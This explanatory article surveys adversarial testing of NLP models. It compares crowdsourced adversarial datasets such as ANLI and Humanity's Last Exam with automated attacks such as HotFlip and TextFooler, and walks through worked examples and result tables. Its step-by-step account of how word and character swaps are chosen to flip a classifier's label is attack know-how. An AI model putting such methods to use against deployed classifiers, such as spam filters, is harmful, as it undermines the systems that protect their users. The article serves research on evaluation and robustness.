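# Testing language models with human-written adversarial data and with automated attacks on a classifier

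## Two ways to find a language model's mistakes on purpose

Adversarial testing of a language model is a deliberate search for inputs that the model gets wrong, and there are two main ways to do it. In adversarial data collection, people write new examples while a target model (the one they are trying to fool) answers live, and other people check the labels. In a classifier attack, an algorithm alters an existing text until the target model's prediction changes. Both methods produce a set of failures, but they do so in such different ways that the two sets may not be evidence of the same thing. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the tasks, the models and what an ordinary test score leaves out.

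### The tasks and the models

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. It gives each label a score, usually a probability, and predicts the label with the highest score.

From about 2018 to 2022, the usual target models were BERT and RoBERTa. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented a network that first learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. It is then given one extra output layer and learns a specific task from labelled examples. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept that design in *RoBERTa* but trained it for longer on about ten times as much text. The large language models of 2026 can do the same tasks from a written instruction, without task-specific training.

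Much of the work concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a context entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. (Many papers call the context the "premise".) Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first very large collection, SNLI, by showing online workers the caption of a photo and asking for one new sentence per label. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with these model answers:

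- Entailment, definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, possibly true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction, definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

People judge which label is right, and they do not always agree. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 of the pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, but all five matched for only 58%. A later collection, MultiNLI (or MNLI), used much the same procedure with contexts from many kinds of speech and writing.

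In span-based question answering, a model answers with a stretch of text instead of a label. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected *SQuAD*, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions, from online workers. Each question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a segment of that paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the correct answer to what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". For BERT, this is still close to classification, since the model scores each word of the paragraph as a possible start and a possible end of the answer.

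### What a high score can hide

Standard accuracy is the share of right answers on test items that nobody chose with a model's errors in mind. Its weakness is that it is an average. Jia and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that a model that relies on superficial cues will do well on average whenever those cues are predictive most of the time.

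In NLI, the hypothesis alone predicts the label surprisingly often. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their contexts. Without the context there is no inference to draw, so the classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is correct 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. The classifier was correct 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI.

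To find out where the information was coming from, they compared how often each word occurs with each label against what chance would give:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

A high value means that a word gives away the label. For contradiction, these words included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", probably because negating a true statement is a quick way for a worker to write a false one. For example, the caption of a woman selling bamboo sticks yields a hypothesis in which she is not taking money for them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 items in one MNLI training set are entailments that contain one of four such negation words. A model that had learned only that "nobody" means contradiction would therefore rarely encounter an entailment that was a counterexample.

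Negation is the best-known cue, but word overlap is another. Workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the context. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the context, compared with 0.2% of the others. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) cites 2019 work by McCoy and colleagues in which high word overlap led models to predict entailment whatever the actual relation. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't help much, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of giveaway in hypotheses that language models wrote.

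A cue can exist in the data without good models using it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Hard items may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap may overstate the effect of the cues. The score on hard items is still far above chance, so the model had learned some inference, though less than its overall score suggests.

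These are old models, but the difficulty has outlived them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from NLI items and measured how much of a system's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

R is 100 if the deletion doesn't lower accuracy and 0 if accuracy falls to the level of guessing. RoBERTa and seven language models that answer directly had R values between 36 and 72 on MNLI, where the deletion should have made many of the items impossible to answer. On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that people wrote to fool live models, the same systems had R values between 14 and 29. An eighth language model, which reasons before it answers, had nearly the same R on both datasets, though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

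They then tested the cue explanation directly on new items that could not have been in any model's training data. With nouns deleted from the items, all eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items that avoided its best-known cues. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", reversed this pattern in all seven models tested. The exact sizes of these differences should be treated with some caution, because most of the new items had a single annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, but within each test the direction was the same for every model.

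With the text intact, though, the eight language models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right, so they can evidently draw the inference without a cue. An ordinary test gives the same score to a system that draws the inference and one that spots the cue. Telling them apart requires items on which they give different answers, and adversarial testing is one way to find such items.

### From images to text

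An adversarial example, for present purposes, is an input chosen because a model gets it wrong although people agree on the right answer. The idea came to language from image recognition, where it has a neat mathematical form. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) writes it as follows, for a model f and an original input x:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′ and l ≠ l′

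The attack searches for the smallest change to x that changes the classifier's label. In a photograph, this change can be a pattern of noise too faint for anyone to notice. A photo of a pig still looks exactly like a pig, but the classifier labels it "airliner". Nobody needs to check the new picture's correct label, because people can't tell the picture from the original.

None of this carries over to text. Words are separate items with no in-between versions, so it is unclear how to define the distance between two sentences, and the usual calculus for minimising it does not directly apply. Preserving meaning is an even greater difficulty. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observed in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers can see any change to a sentence, and replacing a single word can alter what it says. Jia and Liang give the example of a sentence about Tesla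 moving to Chicago in 1880. Changing the name and one digit of the year leaves the sentence looking much the same, but it then states a different fact.

Researchers therefore had to replace "too small to notice" with another criterion. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful altered text as one that fools the model and meets constraints of four kinds: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays sound, the characters overlap enough with the original, and a reader would not suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the purpose. In one example, changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's classification from negative to positive for a review that told readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack.

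According to *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the attack software library TextAttack, adversarial examples include both altered versions of existing inputs and inputs that someone designs from scratch. The page uses the term "adversarial perturbation" only for the altered versions. It also gives an example of the usual measure, the attack success rate. A small classifier got 43 of 200 film reviews wrong before any attack, so the attack skipped them. The attack tried the other 157 and changed the prediction on 128, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%.

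### One item, both methods

Take an invented context:

The town museum has two wings. From March to October, the east wing stayed shut, while the west wing opened every weekday and closed at weekends.

Suppose a dataset already pairs the premise with the hypothesis "In July, visitors could see part of the museum on a Tuesday". The label is entailment, and the target model predicts this label correctly.

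A person trying to fool the model starts with the context and a target label, say entailment again. Her first attempt, "The west wing opened on Wednesdays in May", does not fool it. Her second is "Nobody could visit the museum on a Sunday in July". This follows from the context, since one wing was shut all month and the other closed on Sundays, but the model labels it "contradiction". That is quite possibly because "nobody" appeared with that label so often in its training data. Another person independently judges the pair to be an entailment too, and the example goes into the dataset.

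An algorithm starts from the existing hypothesis, replaces one word at a time with a near-synonym, submits each version to the model and records how far the probability of "entailment" falls. Replacing "visitors" with "guests" lowers it a little. The search stops when replacing "see" with "view" changes the prediction to "neutral". No one reads the result, which keeps the label "entailment" on the assumption that a synonym doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

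The assumption holds in this example. If the algorithm had replaced "part" with "half", the assumption would have failed, because the context doesn't give the sizes of the two wings and the correct answer would be "neutral". The attack would then have counted a correct answer as a mistake. Real attacks are much like this invented one. Alzantot and colleagues changed "runner" to "racer" in a hypothesis about someone heading for a finish line, and a small NLI model's prediction changed from entailment, with 86% confidence, to contradiction, with 43% confidence.

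The two invented mistakes also suggest different faults. Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if it reacts to changes that don't affect the meaning, and overstable if it fails to react to changes that do. Switching labels over "view" is oversensitive, while answering "contradiction" to "nobody" whatever the context says is overstable. Automated methods can target overstability too. Jia and Liang's own method, which is largely automatic, does this by adding a distracting sentence to a SQuAD paragraph. In one case the question concerned a quarterback's age at a particular Super Bowl, and an extra sentence about another quarterback's jersey number at a fictitious "Champ Bowl" changed a system's answer from the right man to the wrong one.

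### Where the methods differ

The plainest difference is that human writers produce new text, while automated attacks alter text already in a dataset. An attack can therefore explore only texts close to existing ones, but each altered text can be compared with its original. The model was right before the swap and wrong after it, and nothing else changed. A person writing a new hypothesis can draw on anything they know about language or the world, but there is no original to compare it with, so the reason for the model's error is left to interpretation.

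The two methods also differ in how they label new text. In adversarial data collection people check the label afresh, whereas in a classifier attack the new text keeps the original's label and an automatic similarity measure replaces the human check. TextFooler, the word-swapping attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), requires the similarity score between the old and new text to be above a set threshold. A count of model failures can be no more reliable than the labels behind it, and a similarity score is a different kind of evidence for a label from a person's answer to the question "does this still follow?"

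Adversarial data collection also gives later researchers a stored dataset, which they can use to test every new model on the same questions. An automated attack gives them a procedure to run on each model. Jin and colleagues ran theirs anew on each model they targeted, so the texts were altered to exploit that model's own weak points. Scores from a re-run attack therefore compare how hard the models are to break, rather than how well they answer the same questions.

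Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. Some use gradients, which describe how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in the input (for text, in the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model). An attacker can compute gradients only with access to the model's internals. Other attacks need only the model's outputs, which may be just a prediction or a probability for every label. Both people and algorithms can work from outputs alone. TextFooler uses predictions and confidence scores, and the people who wrote the ANLI examples for *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) saw the probability of each label after every attempt. However, the writers had at most ten attempts per item, while TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times for a film review of about twenty words.

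Automated attacks depend more on a particular model than human-written data do, but the difference is one of degree. ANLI's writers worked against a BERT model in the first round and RoBERTa models in the two later ones. Because the test sets contain only verified errors, the first-round BERT model scores zero on its own round. Researchers can also store an attack's output and give it to a model that the algorithm never queried. An attack uses the target model's scores to choose each swap, whereas ANLI's writers saw the scores but had to find the next sentence themselves.

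## How people write examples against a live model

Writers produced ANLI's examples in three rounds. In each round, they tried to fool the strongest model that Nie and colleagues could train at the time, and their examples then helped train the next round's target model.

### From context to dataset

The writer, a worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, starts with a short passage and a target label. Depending on the label, the writer must write a hypothesis that is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. The instructions use these descriptions instead of the labels' technical names. After submitting a hypothesis, the writer sees the probability that the model assigns to each label. If the model predicts the target label, the writer tries again with the same passage and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If the model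 predicts a different label, the writer stops and explains why the model might have made the mistake.

One passage, for example, defined melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. When the prediction differs from the target label, either could be wrong, so two other workers judge the pair and a third breaks any tie. Here the first and third workers chose contradiction and the second chose neutral, so the writer's label stood.

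The verifiers determine where the example goes. If two of them agree with the writer, it counts as a verified model error and can go into the training set, the test set or the development set (a second test set that researchers may consult while still adjusting a model). If the first two agree on a different label, they overrule the writer and the example can only be used for training. If there is no agreement, Nie and colleagues discard it. Attempts that did not fool the model also go into the training set, although nobody checks their labels.

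Nie and colleagues kept attempts that didn't fool the model out of the test sets, because only the writer had labeled each one and because they wanted a benchmark that current models would fail. They also balanced the three labels. They reserved some writers for the test sets, because a model can learn the habits of the people who wrote its training data.

### The target models

The round 1 target was a large version of BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For round 2, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa and added two more sources of training data: the examples from round 1 and a fact-checking dataset called FEVER, recast as NLI. For round 3, they added the examples from round 2. The passages came only from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and round 3 added news, fiction, transcripts of trials and presidential debates, and how-to articles.

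In rounds 2 and 3, the target was several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The system picked one copy at random for each attempt to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beat the AI* that some of a model's errors depend on the random seed used in training. They collected questions that a particular BERT model got wrong, then retrained BERT ten times on the same data with different seeds. The original model had given the exact answer to none of the questions in the development set, but the retrained models gave it for 20% on average. For RoBERTa the figure was 16%.

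Picking the model at random makes it harder for a writer to discover one model's quirk and reuse it, but examples that exploit such a quirk can still enter the dataset, because one lucky attempt is enough. ANLI's writers seem to have found mostly faults that the models share, since the RoBERTa models scored only about 20% on the test sets from their own rounds, where guessing would give 33%.

### What a falling error rate measures

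ANLI has 162,865 training items and 3,200 test items, plus another 3,200 for development. Only 9.5% of all attempts were verified errors, so most of the training set consists of attempts that failed to fool the model. The rounds compare as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
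| Limit on tries | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Error rate before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Median seconds per verified error | 125 | 189 | 157 | 190 |

When other people checked the examples, they confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. As real errors became harder to find, a larger share of the apparent ones came from examples whose labels the checkers did not accept.

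Nie and colleagues point out that a lower verified error rate means a better model if the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult. This rate differs from accuracy on a stored test because the questions are new every time and the people writing them adapt to the model. The overall rate was slightly higher in round 3 than in round 2, but the passages had changed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%.

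The much larger fall between rounds 1 and 2 is harder to interpret because the limit on tries doubled. Suppose that writers fool a model on the first attempt for 50 of 100 passages and never on the other 50. With a limit of five tries, they make 50 + 250 = 300 attempts, and the error rate is 17%. With a limit of ten, they make 50 + 500 = 550 attempts, and the error rate is 9%, although the model is the same. These invented numbers are extreme, and RoBERTa was the stronger model on ordinary tests, so some of the improvement was probably real. But the higher limit could account for part of the fall in the error rate and part of the rise in mean tries from 3.4 to 6.4. Pay also rose from round to round.

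*Beat the AI* offers a cleaner comparison. Bartolo and colleagues ran the same procedure against three models of increasing strength: BiDAF, a neural network that predates BERT, and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They trained all three on SQuAD and kept the instructions and the pay the same. The writer reads a SQuAD paragraph, asks a question and highlights the answer. The model then gives its own answer, and the software compares the two by their overlap in words:

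F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that are in the person's answer, and R is the share of the person's words that are in the model's. If the person highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. An F1 above 0.4 counts as a win for the model, so a writer can't win just because the wording differs slightly.

Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. Poor questions don't explain the gap between BiDAF and RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues asked three other people to answer each question in the development and test sets. At least one of them matched the original answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. Counting only answerable questions would, if anything, widen the gap slightly.

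The models rank in the same order as on ordinary SQuAD questions, but RoBERTa's improvement over BiDAF is proportionally smaller when people are trying to fool the model. BiDAF failed to give the exact answer to 34.5% of ordinary questions and RoBERTa to 13.1%, a fall of more than 60%. The writers' success rate was only about a quarter lower against RoBERTa than against BiDAF.

### Showing writers what the model responds to

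ANLI's writers saw only probabilities, so they had to guess which words had led the model to its answer. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) built an interface that gives writers more help. Their writers were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues ordered from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers tried to make the computer answer wrongly, or at least as late as possible.

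While the author types, the interface shows the model's top five guesses and highlights the words that matter most to its prediction. For a neural network, the importance of a word is roughly how much the prediction would change if the word were removed. Removing every word in turn would be slow, so Wallace and colleagues use an approximation:

importance of word i ≈ (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here f is the model's output and vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Multiplying the gradient by vᵢ estimates the effect of setting all those numbers to zero.

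A question about Johannes Brahms illustrates the process. The writer's first clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms some pieces, and the system answers correctly. She notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so she calls him the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead, and the system answers "Frédéric Chopin". A later clue, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", also leads the system to Brahms until she translates it into German. Someone who knows music can still follow both reworded clues.

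115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against a search-based system and 406 against a neural network. The target affected what they wrote. In ordinary test questions, 46% of the names of people, places and other entities also appeared in training questions with the same answer. The figure was 44% in questions written against the neural network and 35% in those written against the search-based system, presumably because that system depends on matching specific words. In interviews, several authors said the most useful feature was learning which of their clues were "stock" clues, used often in earlier questions. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model recognised it immediately.

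Live feedback from a model was the main addition to an older format, *Build It Break It*. Ettinger and colleagues brought that format from computer security to language processing in 2017, with some teams building systems and others trying to break them. Wallace and colleagues note that the breakers wrote their examples without seeing a model's responses.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the format into a public platform, a website where anyone from a crowdworker to a linguist could try to fool live models. The site shows the model's probabilities and has an "inspect model" button that displays how much each word influenced the prediction. It opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

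The NLI task continued ANLI with a fourth round, and two of its changes address weaknesses of the first three. The targets are now two models of different designs, so that the examples are less closely fitted to RoBERTa. Writers are also asked for two separate explanations, one of why the label is right and one of why the model might be wrong. ANLI's writers had often given the first when Nie and colleagues had asked for the second. For example, given a news story about a biker who hit a lamppost, one writer fooled the model with the hypothesis that the lamppost was stationary, and explained that lampposts don't typically move. This is a good reason for the label, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "neutral".

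### Pay, attempts and starting material

Paying writers for every model error gives them a reason to write ambiguous questions, since these fool models too. ANLI therefore paid a bonus only when other people had confirmed the error. In *Beat the AI*, workers received two dollars for a task in which they wrote up to five questions that fooled the model, and the researchers checked samples of their work by hand. They reviewed 5·log₁₀(n) + 1 of a worker's n completed tasks, rounded down, which is 11 out of 100 or 16 out of 1,000. If a worker's success rate fell below 80%, the researchers revoked their access and discarded all their data.

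*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for expert trivia writers, with prizes that depended on a score called AdvScore. The team recruited experts because crowdworkers in preliminary work had often written ambiguous questions, such as who led the "final siege" of Constantinople, a city besieged several times. The score starts from how much more likely a skilled person is than a skilled model to answer correctly, so a question that nobody can answer earns nothing. It goes down if expert players disagree with one another, and up if the question separates strong players from weak ones.

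Even with a better incentive, the questions needed checking. Editing and the players' objections cut the collection from 399 questions to 182. The paper makes comparisons with GPT-4, but the experts wrote the questions in spring 2023 with feedback from two much weaker models, DistilBERT and T5.

The number of attempts also matters. A writer with only one try has to rely on a general idea of what models find difficult, while a writer with ten can watch the probabilities move and keep the changes that work, much as an algorithm does. Wallace and colleagues set no limit on attempts and did not require success, so writers could give up and submit a question that the model answered correctly. As a result, some questions in their collection are hardly adversarial.

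The text people start from affects the examples they write. In ANLI's second round, which used Wikipedia passages containing many dates, 27% of the hypotheses contained numbers. The share fell to 15% in round 3, which added other kinds of text. For Dynabench's sentiment task, Kiela and colleagues compared workers who edited a real review with workers who wrote from scratch. Those who edited usually made substantial changes, and their sentences were more varied.

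Instructions can also affect the examples people write. Workers for *Beat the AI* saw an instruction in the interface to avoid using words from the paragraph in their questions. The longest run of words shared by a question and its paragraph averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and between 2.0 and 2.2 in the new datasets. Some of that difference may come from the instruction rather than from what the writers learned about the models.

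### Large language models as targets

Since 2025, several projects have used the same method against large language models, usually more than one at a time. The best-known is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects. Each question needed a short, checkable answer and a written solution.

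Before a contributor could submit a question, the system ran it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two smaller or earlier versions of o1 if the question had no image. Another copy of GPT-4o judged the answers. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning, the guidelines encouraged contributors to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices.

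The system logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 of them, which then went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers helped contributors improve the questions, and after a second round of review 2,500 were added to the public dataset. The rewards were far larger than a crowdworker's bonus: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question.

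Models sometimes correctly answered questions they had failed during screening. GPT-4o, which had been used in the screening, scored 2.7% on the finished dataset, and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these correct answers to chance in the models' answers and to guessing on multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that models sometimes got right.

Checking answers was harder than in ANLI, where any careful reader can judge, for example, whether a lamppost was stationary. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health.

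*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) cites a higher figure from an outside audit, in which 29% of the biology and chemistry questions conflicted with published research. It blames the incentives, since contributors earned rewards for defeating models while reviewers had little reason to look closely. Part of the disagreement is about method, as Phan and colleagues' own figure rises from 18% to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. Incentives are a plausible explanation, but the audits can't separate the effect of the prizes from the effects of the five-minute limit or the difficulty of the questions.

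Other projects differ mainly in how many models have to fail. For *SciDocBench* (2026), a set of questions about scientific papers, and *WorldBench* (2026), a set about images, at least one of four models must answer wrong. For *ELAIPBench* (2025), on AI research papers, writers must revise each question until all three models fail. If each model independently had a 30% chance of getting a question wrong, the question would pass the first rule 76% of the time and the second less than 3% of the time. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual difference is smaller. *WorldBench* also uses a language model to help the writer, with one button to list facts about the image and another to polish the wording. Some of the wording in its questions therefore comes from a language model.

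These benchmarks mostly test the limits of what models know or can work out. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, returned to tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. They wrote new prompts in May and June 2026 and ran each one four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A prompt qualified if any of the twenty runs failed. They then wrote several close variants of each prompt, and every variant also had to make at least one model fail.

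This produced 315 families of prompts that the researchers considered simple. Four people then tried the original prompt in each family, without tools. Kelly and colleagues removed the 64 families in which fewer than three of the four answered correctly. A further audit removed 115 more, for reasons such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task, which left 136 families.

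## How algorithms alter texts to fool a classifier

When an example fails to fool the model, a person thinks of a new sentence, but an algorithm needs explicit rules for which changes to try, which results to reject and where to search next. Published attacks differ mainly in these rules, which largely determine how often an attack succeeds.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, break every attack down into four parts:

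- The **goal function** decides whether the attack has succeeded. Usually any wrong label counts (an untargeted attack), but an attacker can also demand a particular wrong label (a targeted attack).
- The **transformation** proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two neighbouring letters.
- The **constraints** reject changes that stray too far from the original, for instance because too many words differ.
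- The **search method** decides which changes to try on the model, and in what order.

Of 16 published attacks, eight use the same search method and six take their synonyms from the same set of word vectors, so a new attack often differs from an older one in only one or two parts.

The search matters because each replaceable word multiplies the number of possible texts. If ten words in a review have ten possible substitutes each, the review has 11¹⁰ possible versions, or about 26 billion. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore treats every attack as a search problem with constraints.

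Edits chosen without a search tend to have little effect. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam. They then applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, replacing letters with digits, adding spaces and ending with a polite phrase. The model's confidence changed only slightly in most cases, and it still classified every message as spam.

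A classifier's accuracy under attack means little unless the attack is named, because results vary widely even among real attacks. Morris and colleagues ran five of them on a small LSTM, a type of neural network that predates BERT. Before any attack, it classified 77.3% of sentences from film reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under a word-level version of HotFlip, 59.0% under an attack that makes typing errors, and 2.2% under TextFooler.

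### HotFlip: estimating every swap from the gradient

Gradients let an attacker estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Let e_a be the list of numbers that represents the current character or word inside the model, and e_b the list for a possible replacement. Then:

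estimated rise in loss = (e_b − e_a) · ∇J

Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss J with respect to the numbers at that position. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the replacement's numbers differ from the current ones by (0.3, 0.1). The estimated rise in the loss is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. HotFlip searches for the swap with the highest estimate.

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula for one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the character used and a 0 everywhere else. *OutFlip* (2021) gives the version for words. The two formulas give the same result because the model uses the one-hot vector only to look up the list e in a table.

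The gradient saves a great deal of work. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, there are 13,800 possible single swaps, and testing each would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip needs one run forwards, to compute the loss, and one backwards, to compute the gradient. (Other researchers have used the same estimate to find universal triggers, phrases that mislead a model when added to many different texts.)

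The saving comes at the price of accuracy, because the gradient only describes the slope of the loss at the current text. If a swap moves the representation by Δ, the full change in loss is:

J(e + Δ) − J(e) = ∇J · Δ + terms in Δ² and higher powers

HotFlip keeps only the first term, so its estimate is called first-order. For faint noise in a photograph, Δ is tiny and the other terms hardly matter. But replacing a word or character makes Δ much larger, and the slope can change between the old input and the new one. In the example above, the loss might actually rise by 0.1, or even fall.

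HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each swap. It also uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step instead of only the best one, because a weaker first swap may lead to a stronger combination.

The main target was a character-level network that sorts news articles into four topics. Each swap had to produce a misspelling rather than another real word, and the attack could alter at most 10% of the characters. It succeeded on 98% of the articles. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). A single wrong letter can make such a network treat a word as a different one. For example, the network represented "loral", a misspelling of "local", much as it represented "moral" and "coral".

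Replacing whole words is more likely to change the meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted these swaps. The original word and its replacement had to be the same part of speech, and their vectors needed a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). Stop words such as "the" could not be replaced. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Looser rules would have fooled it on more reviews, but according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), gradient-guided swaps tend to read as nonsense.

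### TextFooler: finding the important words by deletion

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the model's probabilities. Its first step is to measure each word's importance by actually deleting it, where the Quizbowl writers' interface only estimated the effect. For a text X with the correct label Y, the importance of a word w is:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

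F_Y is the probability of label Y. If deleting w changes the prediction to another label Z, the importance also includes the rise in Z's probability, F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X).

TextFooler then goes through the words from most to least important, skipping stop words. For each word, it collects up to 50 candidate replacements whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's vector. Jin and colleagues use vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary word vectors would work poorly because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and so have similar vectors.

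The first filter removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. The second is the similarity check on the whole text, which uses a separate network to turn the old and new versions into one vector each.

The target model then classifies the remaining texts. If any of them changes the prediction, the attack succeeds and TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original. If none does, TextFooler keeps the swap that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if no words are left to replace.

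Take an invented review, "A charming and tender film", and an invented classifier that calls it positive with a probability of 0.92. Deleting the three words that are not stop words gives these invented scores:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.45 | (0.92 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.08) = 0.94 |
| tender | 0.80 | 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12 |
| film | 0.90 | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 |

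Removing "charming" changes the prediction to negative, so the importance of this word has two parts. TextFooler starts with this word and finds five candidates to replace it: "charm", "seductive", "delightful", "lovely" and "quaint". The part-of-speech filter removes "charm" and the sentence filter removes "seductive". The probability of "positive" is 0.93 with "delightful", 0.90 with "lovely" and 0.61 with "quaint". None of these changes the prediction, so TextFooler keeps "quaint", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "tender".

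This time, three candidates pass the filters. The probability of "positive" is 0.55 with "gentle", 0.46 with "sensitive" and 0.41 with "soft". The last two change the prediction. "Soft" lowers the probability further, but the attack returns "A quaint and sensitive film" because "sensitive" keeps the text closer to the original (0.91 against 0.86). The attack has changed two of the five words and used 12 queries: one for the original text, five for the deletions and six for the candidates.

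On real data, Jin and colleagues attacked a separately trained BERT model for each task, using 1,000 test items per dataset:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
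| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MNLI, other genres | 12 | 82.1% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 86 |

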